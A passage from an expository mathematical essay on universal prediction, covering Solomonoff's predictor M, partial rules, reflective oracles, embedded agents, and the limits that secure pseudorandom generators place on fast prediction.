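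Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky proved in 2010 that this ratio tends to zero along every infinite sequence, which completes the proof. They didn't publish the result, and Lattimore and colleagues cite it as a private communication. Andreev and Kumok, who received a copy of the note, point out in *The sum $2^{KM(x)-K(x)}$ over all prefixes x of some binary sequence* (2014) that the ratio does not shrink on the strings 01, 001, 0001 and so on. The final 1 marks where each string ends. This is consistent with the 2010 result because the strings aren't all beginnings of the same sequence.

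### When M's lost probability matters

Ordinary M divides by $M(x)$, which includes programs that print $x$ and nothing more, while normalised M divides by $M(x0)+M(x1)$, which excludes them. Suppose that programs with 40 per cent of the weight in $M(x)$ print the correct bit next, programs with 0.1 per cent print the wrong one, and the rest print nothing more. Ordinary M then gives the correct bit a probability of 0.4, and normalised M gives it about 0.998.

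When the box follows a computable law, the share of probability that M assigns to neither next bit tends to zero with probability one. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence of matching pairs for which this share does not tend to zero. For infinitely many pairs, ordinary M gives the correct second bit a probability below some fixed number less than 1.

They start by building a string $z$ after which M assigns almost no probability to further output. They choose a number $n$ and begin with $z$ empty. They keep improving the lower estimates of $M(z0)$ and $M(z1)$ until one exceeds $2^{-n}$, then add the other bit to $z$ and repeat. Each step discards a continuation with a probability above $2^{-n}$, so there are fewer than $2^n$ steps. Once $z$ stops growing, neither $z0$ nor $z1$ has a probability above $2^{-n}$.

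But $z$ is fairly probable, because a program that contains $n$ can follow this procedure and print $z$. So $M(z)$ is at least about $2^{-K(n)}$. For $n=100$, $K(n)$ is at most about 13 bits plus a constant, whereas each continuation has a probability of at most $2^{-100}$. Almost all of the weight at $z$ therefore comes from programs that print nothing after $z$. One of them is the program that built $z$, which runs forever without finding another estimate above $2^{-100}$.

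Next they join such strings together, each with an $n$ large enough to outweigh everything before it, and double every bit. For any program that prints one of the original records and goes silent, there is a version, longer by only a fixed number of bits, that prints the doubled record but stops just before the second copy of the last bit. So before infinitely many of these second copies, programs that go silent have at least a fixed share of the weight.

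Another version prints the last copy too and then goes silent, which keeps M's probability for the correct copy above a fixed positive number. M's probability for the wrong bit still tends to zero, because it never exceeds normalised M's. An observer who only compares these two probabilities will therefore guess every late copy correctly, even though M assigns the wrong probability to the output ending.

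In this example, ordinary M satisfies the regret bound but doesn't converge, so the bound alone can't prove convergence. Lattimore and colleagues say that other results about M's predictions don't seem to depend on normalising. Bauwens and Kuznetsov define M more broadly, as any maximal semimeasure in Levin's class, and think that the failure occurs for some of these semimeasures but not all.

### How many errors remain

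On a computable sequence, M's total doubt is at most $K\ln 2$ plus a constant. Lattimore and colleagues asked whether a similar bound holds for the predictable bits of a partly random sequence, with the complexity of the rule in place of $K$. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that it doesn't, even for the rule "every even bit is 0". For infinitely many lengths $N$, someone can choose the odd bits so that normalised M's errors on the even bits add up to at least a constant times

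$$\frac{\log N}{(\log\log N)^2}.$$

With logarithms to base 2, this is only about 10 for a record of $2^{1024}$ bits, but it has no upper limit.

The squares of the errors do have a finite sum, so they tend to zero. This gives another proof that normalised M learns these bits, at least for rules that answer on every record, and it doesn't rely on the unpublished result.

To see why the squares have a finite sum, let $q(x)$ be the probability under M that the output begins with $x$ and then breaks the rule for the first time. As before, these probabilities add up to at most one. We want a semimeasure $B$, approximable from below, such that $q(x)$ is rarely large compared with $B(x)$ along any one sequence. At each record where the rule makes a prediction, we can pass all of $B(x)$ on to the predicted bit. M dominates the resulting semimeasure, so M's errors can't often be large.

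We call a record $x$ bad if $q(x)$ exceeds $B(x)/10$. We start with $B$ at zero and let our estimates of $q$ rise. Whenever some sequence has ten bad beginnings, we raise $B$ by the same amount on the longest of them and on all its beginnings, until one of the ten is no longer bad.

To check that $B$'s total probability never exceeds one, we add up the amounts by which $q(x)$ exceeds $B(x)/10$ over all bad records. Raising $B$ by $\delta$ lowers this excess by $\delta/10$ on each of ten records, so the sum falls by at least $\delta$. Only increases in $q$ can raise the sum, and these increases total at most one, so $B$ can rise by at most one overall. When the process is complete, no sequence has ten bad beginnings.

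Bauwens and Kuznetsov do this for the thresholds 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on at once, allowing slightly more bad records at each. Fewer than $i(i+1)2^i$ beginnings of any sequence then have a ratio $q(x)/B(x)$ above $2^{-i}$. Those with a ratio between $2^{-i}$ and $2^{1-i}$ add at most $4i(i+1)2^{-i}$ to the sum of squares, so the total over all $i$ is at most 32. They deal separately with the few records where the ratio exceeds 1. Without squaring, the sum of the corresponding limits is infinite.

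The bound becomes much worse when we go from $B$ back to M. Dominance guarantees only that M's probability is at least about $2^{-K}$ times $B$'s, where $K$ is the complexity of the rule, so M's errors could be $2^K$ times as large. The resulting bound on the squared errors is proportional to $4^K$, which is about a trillion for a 20-bit rule, whereas the bound for the coin of complexity 20 was 6.9. Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether the exponential factor is necessary in general. For classifiers that run within a fixed computable time limit, they reduce it to roughly the cube of the program's length.

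### A fair coin and an adversary

In Garrabrant's second question, the even bits are free instead of the odd ones. A fair coin produces the odd bits, and an adversary, who may be incomputable, chooses each even bit after seeing all earlier bits but not future tosses. The question is whether M's probability for the coin's bits tends to 1/2.

One reply cited the theorem on selected bits as a related result, but its author had no proof for this case. The theorem's proof doesn't carry over easily, because it cuts programs off when they break the rule, and no single bit can break the rule that a coin is fair.

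Two easier cases follow from earlier results. If the adversary follows a computable law, the whole box does too, and Solomonoff's theorem gives convergence with probability one. Convergence also holds with probability one if M's total expected loss on the adversary's bits, measured in bits, is never more than a fixed amount below the number of those bits. M can then offset only a fixed amount of extra loss on the coin's bits, so the regret bound limits its total error there.

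The difficult case is an adversary whose bits M can partly predict. If M gave one side of the fair coin a probability of 0.6, it would lose an extra 0.03 bits per toss on average. It could offset this loss by giving each of the adversary's bits a probability of about 0.51, so the regret bound doesn't rule out such an error on every toss. This doesn't show that any adversary can cause these errors. Lattimore and colleagues listed the case of rules that specify probabilities, not definite bits, as an open problem. Kusum solves it for the other universal predictor but notes that this doesn't resolve it for M.

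### Hypotheses about only part of the data

Each of M's components gives probabilities for every bit, even those that nobody knows how to predict. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) allows hypotheses that leave some bits open. An incomplete model is a convex set of measures, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. The rule "the second bit of each pair repeats the first" becomes the set of all measures that make the rule certain to hold, whatever probabilities they give the first bits. The model doesn't assign probabilities to its members.

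We can't put such a model into an ordinary Bayesian mixture, because Bayes' rule needs a single probability for the record under each hypothesis. Under the copying model, the probability of the record 00 can be any number from zero to one, depending on which of the model's measures we use.

Kosoy uses a betting market instead. The forecast sets the prices of bets on future symbols, so every bet has zero expected profit under the forecast. If the forecast lies outside a model's set of measures, then because the set is convex, some bet has a positive expected profit under every measure in it. Suppose the first bit of a pair is a 1 and the forecast gives another 1 a probability of 0.8. A gambler can pay 0.8 for a ticket worth 1 if the next bit is a 1. If the copying model is true, the gambler is certain to gain 0.2.

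Each model has gamblers who place such bets. A fixed-point theorem shows that on every turn there are prices at which all the gamblers together can't make a net profit. No single gambler can then make an unlimited profit, so the gamblers of a true model can't keep finding profitable bets against the forecast.

For any countable list of incomplete models, Kosoy proves that some forecaster converges, with probability one, to every model on the list that the box's law satisfies, even if the box reacts to the forecasts. If the list contains the copying model and the box satisfies it, the forecaster's probability that the two bits of the pair ten places ahead will match tends to 1, before either bit has appeared. Lattimore and colleagues' theorem covers the second bit of a pair only after the first is known. Another incomplete model can require a probability of 1/2 for every odd bit and leave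 the even bits free. With that model on the list, Kosoy's forecaster can converge to 1/2 on the odd bits, which is what Garrabrant wanted from M.

Models can also restrict probabilities without fixing them. In Kosoy's example, a box has three possible symbols, each of which always has a probability of at least 0.1. This fits any process observed through a sensor that reports a symbol at random 30 per cent of the time.

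In a mixture of complete measures, the weight goes to the components that best predict the whole record. Several incomplete models can be true of the same box, and the forecaster learns them all without needing a component that combines them.

The theorem guarantees convergence but gives no rate, and the fixed-point theorem shows that suitable prices exist without giving a practical way to find them. If the list includes every computable sequence as a model with a single member, Putnam's argument shows that no computable forecaster can provide the guarantee. The convergence is also weaker than strong merging, because events count for less the further they lie in the future, so the probability that all later pairs will match need not tend to 1.

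We can handle the copying rule without a market. Kosoy notes that if we only want to predict the next symbol, an established method called "sleeping experts" covers examples like this one. Each expert makes predictions on some turns and sleeps on the others. The forecast is the weighted average of the awake experts' predictions, and after each bit we update only those experts' weights, keeping their total the same. This treats every sleeping expert as if it agreed with the forecast, so its weight doesn't change. On the turns when an expert with initial weight $w$ is awake, the forecast's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most $-\log_2 w$ bits.

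If the copying expert starts with a weight of $2^{-10}$, the forecast loses at most 10 bits in total on the copies, however the box chooses the first bits. An expert that starts with the same weight and gives probability 1/2 on the odd turns solves Garrabrant's version. The expected squared errors on the coin's bits then add up to at most 3.5. If the list of experts is computable, the forecast is too, so Putnam's argument also applies to it.

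Bauwens and Kuznetsov describe a universal predictor for classification that treats the inputs as given and assigns probabilities only to the labels. Its total error on the labels is at most $k\ln 2$ plus a constant for a classifier of complexity $k$, even without normalising. If the classifier labels everything 0, adversarially chosen inputs can push normalised M's total error past any limit, but this predictor's total stays below a constant. Hutter's AIXI uses a predictor of this kind to model its environment.

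## A box that contains a universal predictor

A box may also contain a predictor much like the one predicting it. Suppose Ann and Bob play matching pennies, and each is a black box to the other. On every turn, each picks a 0 or a 1 without seeing the other's choice. Ann wins if the bits match, and Bob wins if they differ. Both apply M to the shared record of past turns to guess the other's next bit. Ann then plays her guess, and Bob plays the opposite of his.

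On every turn, exactly one player guesses wrong. Bob is wrong if the bits match, and Ann is wrong if they differ. A wrong guess means that M gave the actual bit a probability of at most 1/2, so M's total log loss on the record grows by at least one bit a turn. If a program could print the record, that loss would stay below a fixed limit. The record is therefore incomputable, and M's convergence theorems don't apply to either player.

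Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, say the problem arises because M's hypotheses are all Turing machines, but no Turing machine can compute M. AIXI plans with a prior of this kind, so it can't accurately model a game in which its opponent is another AIXI.

### The grain of truth

A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives the true source positive weight. The phrase comes from game theory. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that the players of a repeated game converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium if each has a grain of truth about the others' strategies and plays the best response to its beliefs. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain more than a small amount by changing only its own strategy.

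In machine learning, this condition is called realizability. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, points out that assuming realizability can lead to a contradiction in a game, because the other players' behavior depends on what they expect. For an ordinary source, the assumption may be false, but it is usually consistent.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose the list of possible strategies contains those that cooperate until some fixed turn, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever, along with the one that never defects first. A player who expects the opponent to use one of these should cooperate until the opponent's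 defection seems close, then defect for good. That plan is on the list, so two such players have a grain of truth about each other. If "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, is added, the best response to the longer list is no longer on it, and adding that response can change what the best response is.

Until 2016, the only known lists that avoided this problem were small ones like the first. Giving the predictor a halting oracle recreates the problem at the next level of computability, and Kusum notes that every deterministic oracle does the same.

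### A predictor too large for its own hypotheses

Limiting the predictor's computing time doesn't remove the problem. Soares considers a predictor that includes only programs up to a certain length that run for at most $t$ steps per turn. Suppose the length limit is 20 bits and $t$ is 1,000. There are about two million such programs, so running them all can take two billion steps per turn. Any world containing this predictor must also carry out those steps, far more than the 1,000 allowed, so the predictor gives zero probability to every world in which it exists. A new predictor with $t$ raised to two billion would include worlds containing the old one, but would itself need about four quadrillion steps per turn.

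Soares concludes that a predictor inside the world must reason about worlds it can't compute. Such a predictor could know a program exactly and still be uncertain what the program will print, which is called logical uncertainty. His three choices for defining the prediction problem also become harder. For example, the possible sources should now be worlds that contain the predictor, but nobody has precisely defined what it means for a Turing machine to contain an algorithm.

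### Does the true source have to be a hypothesis?

Specialists on AIXI have rejected the premise that good prediction requires the true source to be among the hypotheses. One of them argued that no agent, human or artificial, fully understands its own workings. In this view, an agent needs to learn how its observations depend on earlier observations and actions, which AIXI does.

The regret bound supports this reply. Suppose Soares's bounded predictor watches a blinking lamp. A program that simulates the whole world, including the predictor, is too slow to be one of its hypotheses, but a fast program that prints 0101… predicts the lamp perfectly. In matching pennies, M loses at least one bit a turn, but no computable predictor can beat M by more than a fixed number of bits on the same record. *Embedded Agency* accepts this guarantee and says that AIXI assumes computable algorithms rather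 than a computable world.

The survey also notes that when the true source is missing from the mixture, the weights may oscillate forever, the probabilities may be miscalibrated, and estimates of averages or hidden causes may be badly wrong. A mixture of two coins, with biases 1/4 and 3/4, shows the first two failures if the box tosses a fair coin. Each 1 triples the odds in favor of the 3/4 coin, and each 0 divides them by three. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of 1s and 0s typically differ by around a hundred, so almost all the weight is on one of the two wrong coins. Later it shifts to the other, and it keeps switching forever. The mixture's total loss stays within one bit of the better coin's, as the bound requires, but both lose about 1.2 bits per toss, compared with 1 for always predicting 1/2.

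M includes the fair coin, so it would not make this mistake. But it has no component for Bob, and the regret bound alone doesn't rule out similar oscillations in its forecasts of him.

Another limit appears when the record depends on which predictor is used. Suppose a box emits 0s while the room is cool, but emits fair coin tosses once the predictor's computer has heated the room. A large approximation of M would heat the room and then lose about one bit per turn. Its regret would be small, because "always 0" does even worse on the same tosses. But if the observer had used "always 0" from the start, the room would have stayed cool and the loss would have been zero. The regret bound compares predictors on one record, not on the different records they would have caused. Soares describes a similar game, in which a box of prizes destroys itself if the agent's computation gives off too much heat.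 He also asks whether a predictor should score better for making its environment easier to predict.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study an agent that uses M to model its actions and observations as a single sequence. The process that chooses the actions is harder to compute than any of M's hypotheses, so they treat the actions as if an adversary picked them. In their simplest environment, the agent's reward on each turn is the bit it has just played. This is the copying rule again, so some sequence of actions makes M's total loss on the rewards grow without limit. Normalised M, however, learns every deterministic environment of this kind. They don't know whether the agent itself would ever choose the actions that make M fail.

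The specialists are therefore right about total log loss, but that doesn't guarantee good forecasts of Bob. One way to get a stronger guarantee is to find a class of hypotheses large enough to include him.

### An oracle that may answer at random

Ann could try to predict Bob by running his program, but if Bob's program runs hers, neither computation ever finishes. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid this with an oracle that answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. These programs can also toss coins. A question names a program $T$, a record $x$ and a fraction $p$, and asks whether $T$, given $x$, prints a 1 with probability greater than $p$. The oracle is reflective if its answers satisfy two conditions:

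$$T(1\mid x)>p\ \Rightarrow\ \text{always yes},\qquad T(0\mid x)>1-p\ \Rightarrow\ \text{always no}.$$

If neither condition applies, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random.

This avoids a contradiction even for a program that queries the oracle on whether it will print a 1 with probability above 1/2, then prints a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability $r$, the program prints a 1 with probability $1-r$. If $r$ were below 1/2, then $1-r$ would be above 1/2, so the oracle would always have to answer yes, making $r$ equal to 1. If $r$ were above 1/2, it would similarly have to be 0. The only consistent value is $r=1/2$. The program then prints a 1 with probability exactly 1/2, a borderline case in which the oracle may randomise. If the threshold is 0.6 instead, the oracle must answer yes with probability 0.4.

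Some programs may never print anything. Suppose one prints a 1 with probability 0.5 and a 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for every $p$ below 0.5 and no for every $p$ above 0.7. In the version that Kusum uses, its answers switch from yes to no at a single value between these two. Anyone with the oracle can find that value to any accuracy by repeatedly halving the interval, then use it as the program's probability of printing a 1. This assigns the missing 0.2 to the two symbols, so every program defines a proper measure. A mixture of these measures, unlike M, loses no probability to programs that stop printing.

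The same freedom keeps a reflective oracle from solving the halting problem. A program can simulate another program and print a 1 if that program halts. If the simulated program halts, the oracle must return the answer that a 1 is more likely than not. If it never halts, nothing is printed, and the oracle can return the same answer. Leike and colleagues prove that no single program can decide halting with every reflective oracle.

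They also show how to construct such an oracle in the limit. A search lists all the questions and, at stage $k$, tries approximate answers to the first $k$ of them. It checks whether the answers are consistent by running the programs in those questions for $k$ steps. If no extension of the current answers is consistent, it goes back and changes an earlier one. There are finitely many possibilities at each stage, and Fallenstein and colleagues had already proved that some reflective oracle exists, so the search never runs out of options. The answer to each question eventually settles, which makes the oracle limit-computable.

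### Predictors that include each other

Fix one reflective oracle, $O$. We can list all the programs that use it, turn each into a measure as above, and mix those measures with weights based on program length. An oracle program can approximate this weighted sum from below, and the oracle can turn the result into a proper measure, which we can call $\xi^O$. So $\xi^O$ is one of the measures on the list, and it dominates all the others:

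$$\xi^O(x)\ \ge\ 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

for every measure $\nu$ on the list and every record $x$. Any program that has $O$ can calculate the next-bit forecasts of $\xi^O$ to any accuracy, so other hypotheses can use them.

If Ann and Bob use $\xi^O$ in place of M, both are oracle programs, and each gives the other positive weight. The proof of Solomonoff's theorem requires only this dominance, so it applies here. Their forecasts converge, with probability one, to the true probabilities of each other's moves.

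We might still try to defeat $\xi^O$ with a box of the kind Putnam used. The box queries the oracle on whether $\xi^O$ gives the next 1 a probability above 1/2, and emits a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if it is no. This box is also an oracle program, so $\xi^O$ must learn to predict it. Whenever the forecast isn't exactly 1/2, the box's next bit is certain and the forecast misses it by more than 1/2, which adds more than 1/4 to the sum of squared errors. For a box with a 50-bit program, the expected sum is at most about 17.3, ignoring the constant, so there are fewer than 70 such turns on average. On all the other turns the forecast is exactly 1/2 and the oracle answers at random, so in the long run the box behaves like a fair coin.

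This works only for boxes that have nothing stronger than the shared oracle. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a box with a halting oracle can calculate the forecasts of the corresponding $\xi^O$ and defeat it by always outputting the less likely bit.

Fallenstein and colleagues show that players who use a reflective oracle to choose their best move in a single game play a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, each plays 0 and 1 with equal probability, and the randomness comes from the oracle. They also show that every Nash equilibrium of such a game arises from some reflective oracle. For example, if two drivers approach each other and must both keep left or both keep right, one oracle leads them both to keep left and another leads them both to keep right. The guarantee of equilibrium therefore depends on the players sharing an oracle, and there is no obvious reason why separately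 designed predictors would share one.

Good forecasts don't ensure good play either. Leike and colleagues describe a game of matching pennies in which Ann repeats heads, heads, tails while Bob always plays heads. Bob wins a third of the turns and could win them all by playing the opposite of Ann's pattern. But neither player knows the rules at the start, and Bob's prior makes him expect never to win again if he departs from heads. The same kind of prior can keep AIXI on a bad policy. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem doesn't apply, because it requires players who know the game. Leike and colleagues prove that players converge to an approximate equilibrium if they use Thompson sampling, repeatedly picking a hypothesis at random according to its current weight and acting as if it were true.

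### What the reflective predictor learns from partial rules

Some hypotheses are hybrids that follow a partial rule where it applies and copy the predictor elsewhere. M may not dominate these hybrids, but $\xi^O$ does, because other hypotheses can use its forecasts. Kusum builds her results on this.

Her main theorem covers rules that limit the probability of the next bit without fixing it. For each record $x$, a computable rule gives a lower bound $l(x)$ and an upper bound $u(x)$ on the probability of a 1. Suppose the box's law $\mu$ always respects these bounds, and let $d_t$ be the distance from $\xi^O$'s forecast on turn $t$ to the allowed interval, which is zero if the forecast lies inside it. Then

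$$2\,\mathbf E_\mu\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}d_t^2\Bigr]\ \le\ \bigl(K(l,u)+C\bigr)\ln 2,$$

where $K(l,u)$ is the complexity of the two bounds and $C$ doesn't depend on them. With probability one, the distance therefore tends to zero. The law itself need not be computable, even with the oracle.

The proof builds a hypothesis that moves $\xi^O$'s forecast to the nearest allowed value. Suppose the forecast is 0.3 and the rule allows anything from 0.5 to 0.7. The new hypothesis then predicts 0.5. If the true probability is 0.6, this saves about 0.25 bits on average that turn, and it saves at least 0.126 bits on average for any true probability in the interval. By dominance, the total savings can't exceed the hypothesis's complexity plus a constant, so $\xi^O$ can't stay outside the allowed intervals by a fixed amount forever.

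The bound has the same form as Solomonoff's bound for a fully computable law, but the known bound for normalised M on a partial rule grows exponentially with the rule's complexity.

The theorem covers selected bits if the upper and lower bounds are equal on those bits' turns and leave the other turns free. The rules for the selected bits can be deterministic, such as "the second bit repeats the first", or random. In Garrabrant's case of a fair coin and an adversary, both bounds are 1/2 on the coin's turns, so the forecasts of $\xi^O$ for the coin tend to 1/2 with probability one.

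Kusum's proof doesn't settle the question for ordinary M, because it requires hypotheses that can use the predictor's own forecasts. Wyeth and Hutter think the positive result for normalised M probably doesn't extend to random rules, but they too leave this open.

The same method gives a form of calibration that holds on every sequence, not just with probability one. Suppose $\xi^O$ keeps giving forecasts near 0.7 but only 60 per cent of those bits are 1s. A hypothesis that slightly lowered those forecasts would gain on $\xi^O$ without limit, which dominance forbids. Kusum's result gives less weight to forecasts near the edges of a range, so it is consistent with the existence of sequences on which sharper calibration tests fail. An outside adversary with more computing power could produce such a sequence by emitting a 0 whenever the forecast is just above 1/2 and a 1 otherwise. A test that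 gives full weight to every forecast above 1/2 would detect the error, but a test whose weight falls to zero at 1/2 can miss it if the forecasts get closer and closer to 1/2.

Kusum also constructs a universal predictor whose forecasts contain enough information to calculate every hypothesis on the list. After each record that consists of some number of 1s followed by a single 0, the predictor's probability for a 1 is $1/3+q/3$, where $q$ is the forecast of a particular hypothesis after a particular record. Anyone who knows the coding can recover $q$. Any infinite sequence begins with at most one of these coding records, so the coding adds at most about 1.6 bits of loss.

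### Predictors that forecast their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* applies these ideas to agents that predict both their own actions and their observations. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, and reflective oracles ensure that the true universe is among the hypotheses. Earlier in 2025, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* used reflective oracles to construct a single agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

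In a universe of this kind, an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents do. A prior based on program length favors universes with similar agents, because one description can serve for several of them. Describing Ann and Bob takes about 2,000 bits if they run different 1,000-bit programs, but only about 1,000 bits plus a short instruction to use the program twice if they run the same one. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence may cooperate with an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, because it expects the copy to make the same choice. Under the usual analysis, which treats the two choices as independent, each agent should defect.

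These agents converge to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is approximately the best response to its own beliefs, including those about how its actions relate to other agents' actions. Accurate forecasts are therefore not enough to make them cooperate, because an agent that treats its choice as unrelated to its copy's choice would still defect.

None of this solves Soares's version of the problem, because predictors with a reflective oracle have unlimited computing time. Wyeth and Hutter call this the main serious limitation of a reflective version of AIXI, though they consider the approach otherwise excellent. A limit-computable oracle makes it possible to approximate these predictors, but deadlines cause the same trouble as they do for M.

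## A computable box and a predictor with limited time

The predictor's time limit matters even when the box runs a short, fast program and contains no oracle. Suppose the box contains a 2,000-bit pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks like coin tosses. Someone tosses a coin 128 times to choose the seed and then seals the box.

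This box runs a fixed program, made up of the generator and the seed, so M's total loss never exceeds 2,128 bits, ignoring the constant.

An observer who knows the generator could get similar results by running it on every possible seed and discarding those whose output doesn't match the record. After about 150 bits, the true seed is almost certainly the only one left. But there are about $3.4\times10^{38}$ seeds, and a computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about eleven trillion years to test them all.

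Every such box has some fast predictor that makes no mistakes, because a predictor could have the right seed written into it. The claim that fast predictors fail must therefore be about a predictor chosen before the seed is drawn.

### What a secure generator guarantees

*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys how much computing time learning and compression take. It defines pseudorandomness through tests, which are programs that read $n$ bits and output yes or no. A test's advantage is the difference between its chance of outputting yes when the bits come from the generator with a random seed and its chance when they come from $n$ coin tosses. A generator is cryptographically secure if every fast test has a negligible advantage, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. For a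 single 128-bit generator, the practical requirement is that no test achieves a noticeable advantage with much less computation than trying all the seeds.

Any fast rule that predicts a generator's next bit better than chance can be turned into a test that distinguishes the generator's output from coin tosses. Suppose the rule guesses bit 500 from the first 499 bits and is right 51 per cent of the time. It would be right only half the time on coin tosses, so a test that answers yes whenever the rule is right has an advantage of 0.01. No fast test has a noticeable advantage against a secure generator, so no fast rule can predict any of its bits noticeably better than chance.

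The converse also holds, by what cryptographers call a hybrid argument. Suppose a test has an advantage of 0.1 on 1,000 bits. Consider sequences whose first $i$ bits come from the generator and whose other bits are coin tosses. As $i$ goes from 0 to 1,000, the test's chance of outputting yes changes by 0.1 in total, so at some step it changes by at least 0.0001. The sequences before and after that step differ only in the source of one bit. The test's output must therefore depend on the value the generator gives that bit, and we can use that output to guess the bit with probability at least 0.5001.

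The guarantee also implies a bound on log loss. A predictor's probabilities for all records of $n$ bits add up to one, so at most $2^{n-20}$ records can have a probability of $2^{-(n-20)}$ or more. On coin tosses, the predictor therefore has at most a one-in-a-million chance of a total loss of $n-20$ bits or less. If a fast predictor did this noticeably more often on the generator's output, it could be used to distinguish that output from coin tosses. So on a million bits from a secure generator, any fast predictor loses at least 999,980 bits, except with a probability of about one in a million, while M loses at most 2,128 bits.

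Changing the weights in the mixture doesn't close this gap. A speed prior, for example, gives less weight to programs that take longer to run, but the generator runs quickly. The search for the seed takes a long time, and a mixture has to do some equivalent of that search whatever weights it uses.

### Fast prediction and one-way functions

Nobody has proved that secure generators exist. They exist if and only if one-way functions do, as Goldberg and colleagues note. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. The standard candidate is multiplication of two large primes, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. A proof that one-way functions exist would also show that P does not equal NP, which is still an open problem.

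The survey defines efficient extrapolation, a version of Solomonoff's task with a time limit. The source can be any randomised program of up to $s$ bits that runs for up to $t$ steps and prints $m$ blocks of symbols. The predictor sees all the blocks before a randomly chosen position and must print its own next block. The distribution of that block must be within $\varepsilon$ of the true conditional distribution, except with probability $\delta$. The predictor's running time must be polynomial in the block length, $m$, $s$, $t$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$, and the guarantee applies only when $m$ is large enough.

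A secure generator makes this impossible. Let the source draw a 128-bit seed and print a million bits. All the randomness comes from the seed, so the uncertainties about successive bits, each measured given the bits before it, add up to at most 128 bits. That is less than 0.0002 bits per position, so the true conditional distribution is almost certain about nearly every bit. An extrapolator with $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$ would then match about 81 per cent of the bits, and it would be a very good test. (Strictly, the argument needs generators with longer and longer seeds, because "fast" has no exact meaning for a single length.)

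In their survey, Goldberg and colleagues compare extrapolation with four less demanding kinds of learning. In the weakest, the learner sees some labelled examples and then only has to guess, slightly better than chance, the labels that a randomly chosen function gives to random inputs. Even this kind of learning would rule out one-way functions. They add that the success of practical machine learning doesn't contradict this, because its algorithms aren't known to have such guarantees for arbitrary functions or to break standard cryptography.

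Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin showed the converse in 1990: if one-way functions don't exist, fast universal prediction is possible on average. Consider the function that takes a program and a string of coin tosses, runs the program on them for a limited time, and returns the beginning of its output. This function is easy to compute, so if no function is one-way, some fast algorithm can invert it. A fast algorithm can also choose at random among the programs and tosses that fit a given record, with roughly the right probabilities. To predict the next symbol, we run the chosen program a little further. Over many repetitions, each symbol occurs with about the probability that a time-limited mixture would give it.

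The inverter is accurate only on average over the records that the mixture produces. If it fails on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them, it may fail on up to a fraction $\varepsilon\,2^{K}$ of the records from a particular source with weight $2^{-K}$. The guarantee is still useful for simple sources, because a fast algorithm can make $\varepsilon$ small enough to offset the factor of $2^{K}$, but it is useless for a source with weight $2^{-100}$.

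The time-bounded complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it within $t$ steps. Unlike $K$, it is computable, since we can try every program for $t$ steps, but the search takes exponential time. According to the survey, a fast algorithm that estimated time-bounded complexity for every string would make efficient extrapolation possible. It is not yet known whether such an algorithm would also make all problems in NP easy on typical inputs.

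### When the program is known but too slow

The observer may know the box's program and still lack the time to run it. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (Garrabrant, 2015) gives an example in which a mixture of fast programs settles on the wrong probabilities. In this example, the predictor has to guess each output long before anyone could calculate it, so its guesses can be checked only much later.

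Let $f(n)$ be a bit that takes $2^n$ steps to compute. Suppose that in fewer steps, nobody can predict it better than by treating it as a coin that shows 1 with probability 1/3. For even $n$, the box's output number $n$ is $f(n)$. Output number $2k+1$ is 1 if $f(2k+1)$ and $f(10^k)$ differ, and 0 if they agree. Two such coins differ with probability 4/9, so the right forecast for each odd-numbered output is 1 with probability 4/9.

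The predictor may spend $n^2$ steps on output $n$. By the time it reaches output $10^k$, it can compute $f(2k+1)$ but has no information about $f(10^k)$, so the right forecast is 1/3. Suppose $f(2k+1)=0$, so that outputs $2k+1$ and $10^k$ are the same. A program that guesses them independently, with the right probabilities, gets both right with probability 4/27 if they are 1s and 10/27 if they are 0s. A program that repeats its earlier guess gets both right with probability 4/9 if they are 1s and 5/9 if they are 0s.

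Each such pair therefore raises the copying program's weight by a factor of at least 1.5 relative to the honest one. If $f(2k+1)=1$, a program that reverses its earlier guess gains in the same way. The mixture's forecasts at the powers of ten eventually switch between 4/9 and 5/9. The mixture gives more weight to components whose guesses are right together, even though a guess made in ignorance is no evidence about a later bit.

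### Networks that learn weak generators

Many generators in everyday use are far from secure. A linear congruential generator computes each number from the one before by

$$x_{t+1}=(a\,x_t+c)\bmod m,$$

where "mod $m$" means the remainder after division by $m$. With $m=16$, $a=5$, $c=3$ and a starting value of 1, it prints 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6 and then repeats. The numbers look irregular, but they alternate between odd and even. Their last two binary digits repeat every four numbers, and their last three repeat every eight. If we take every fourth number, we get 1, 5, 9, 13.

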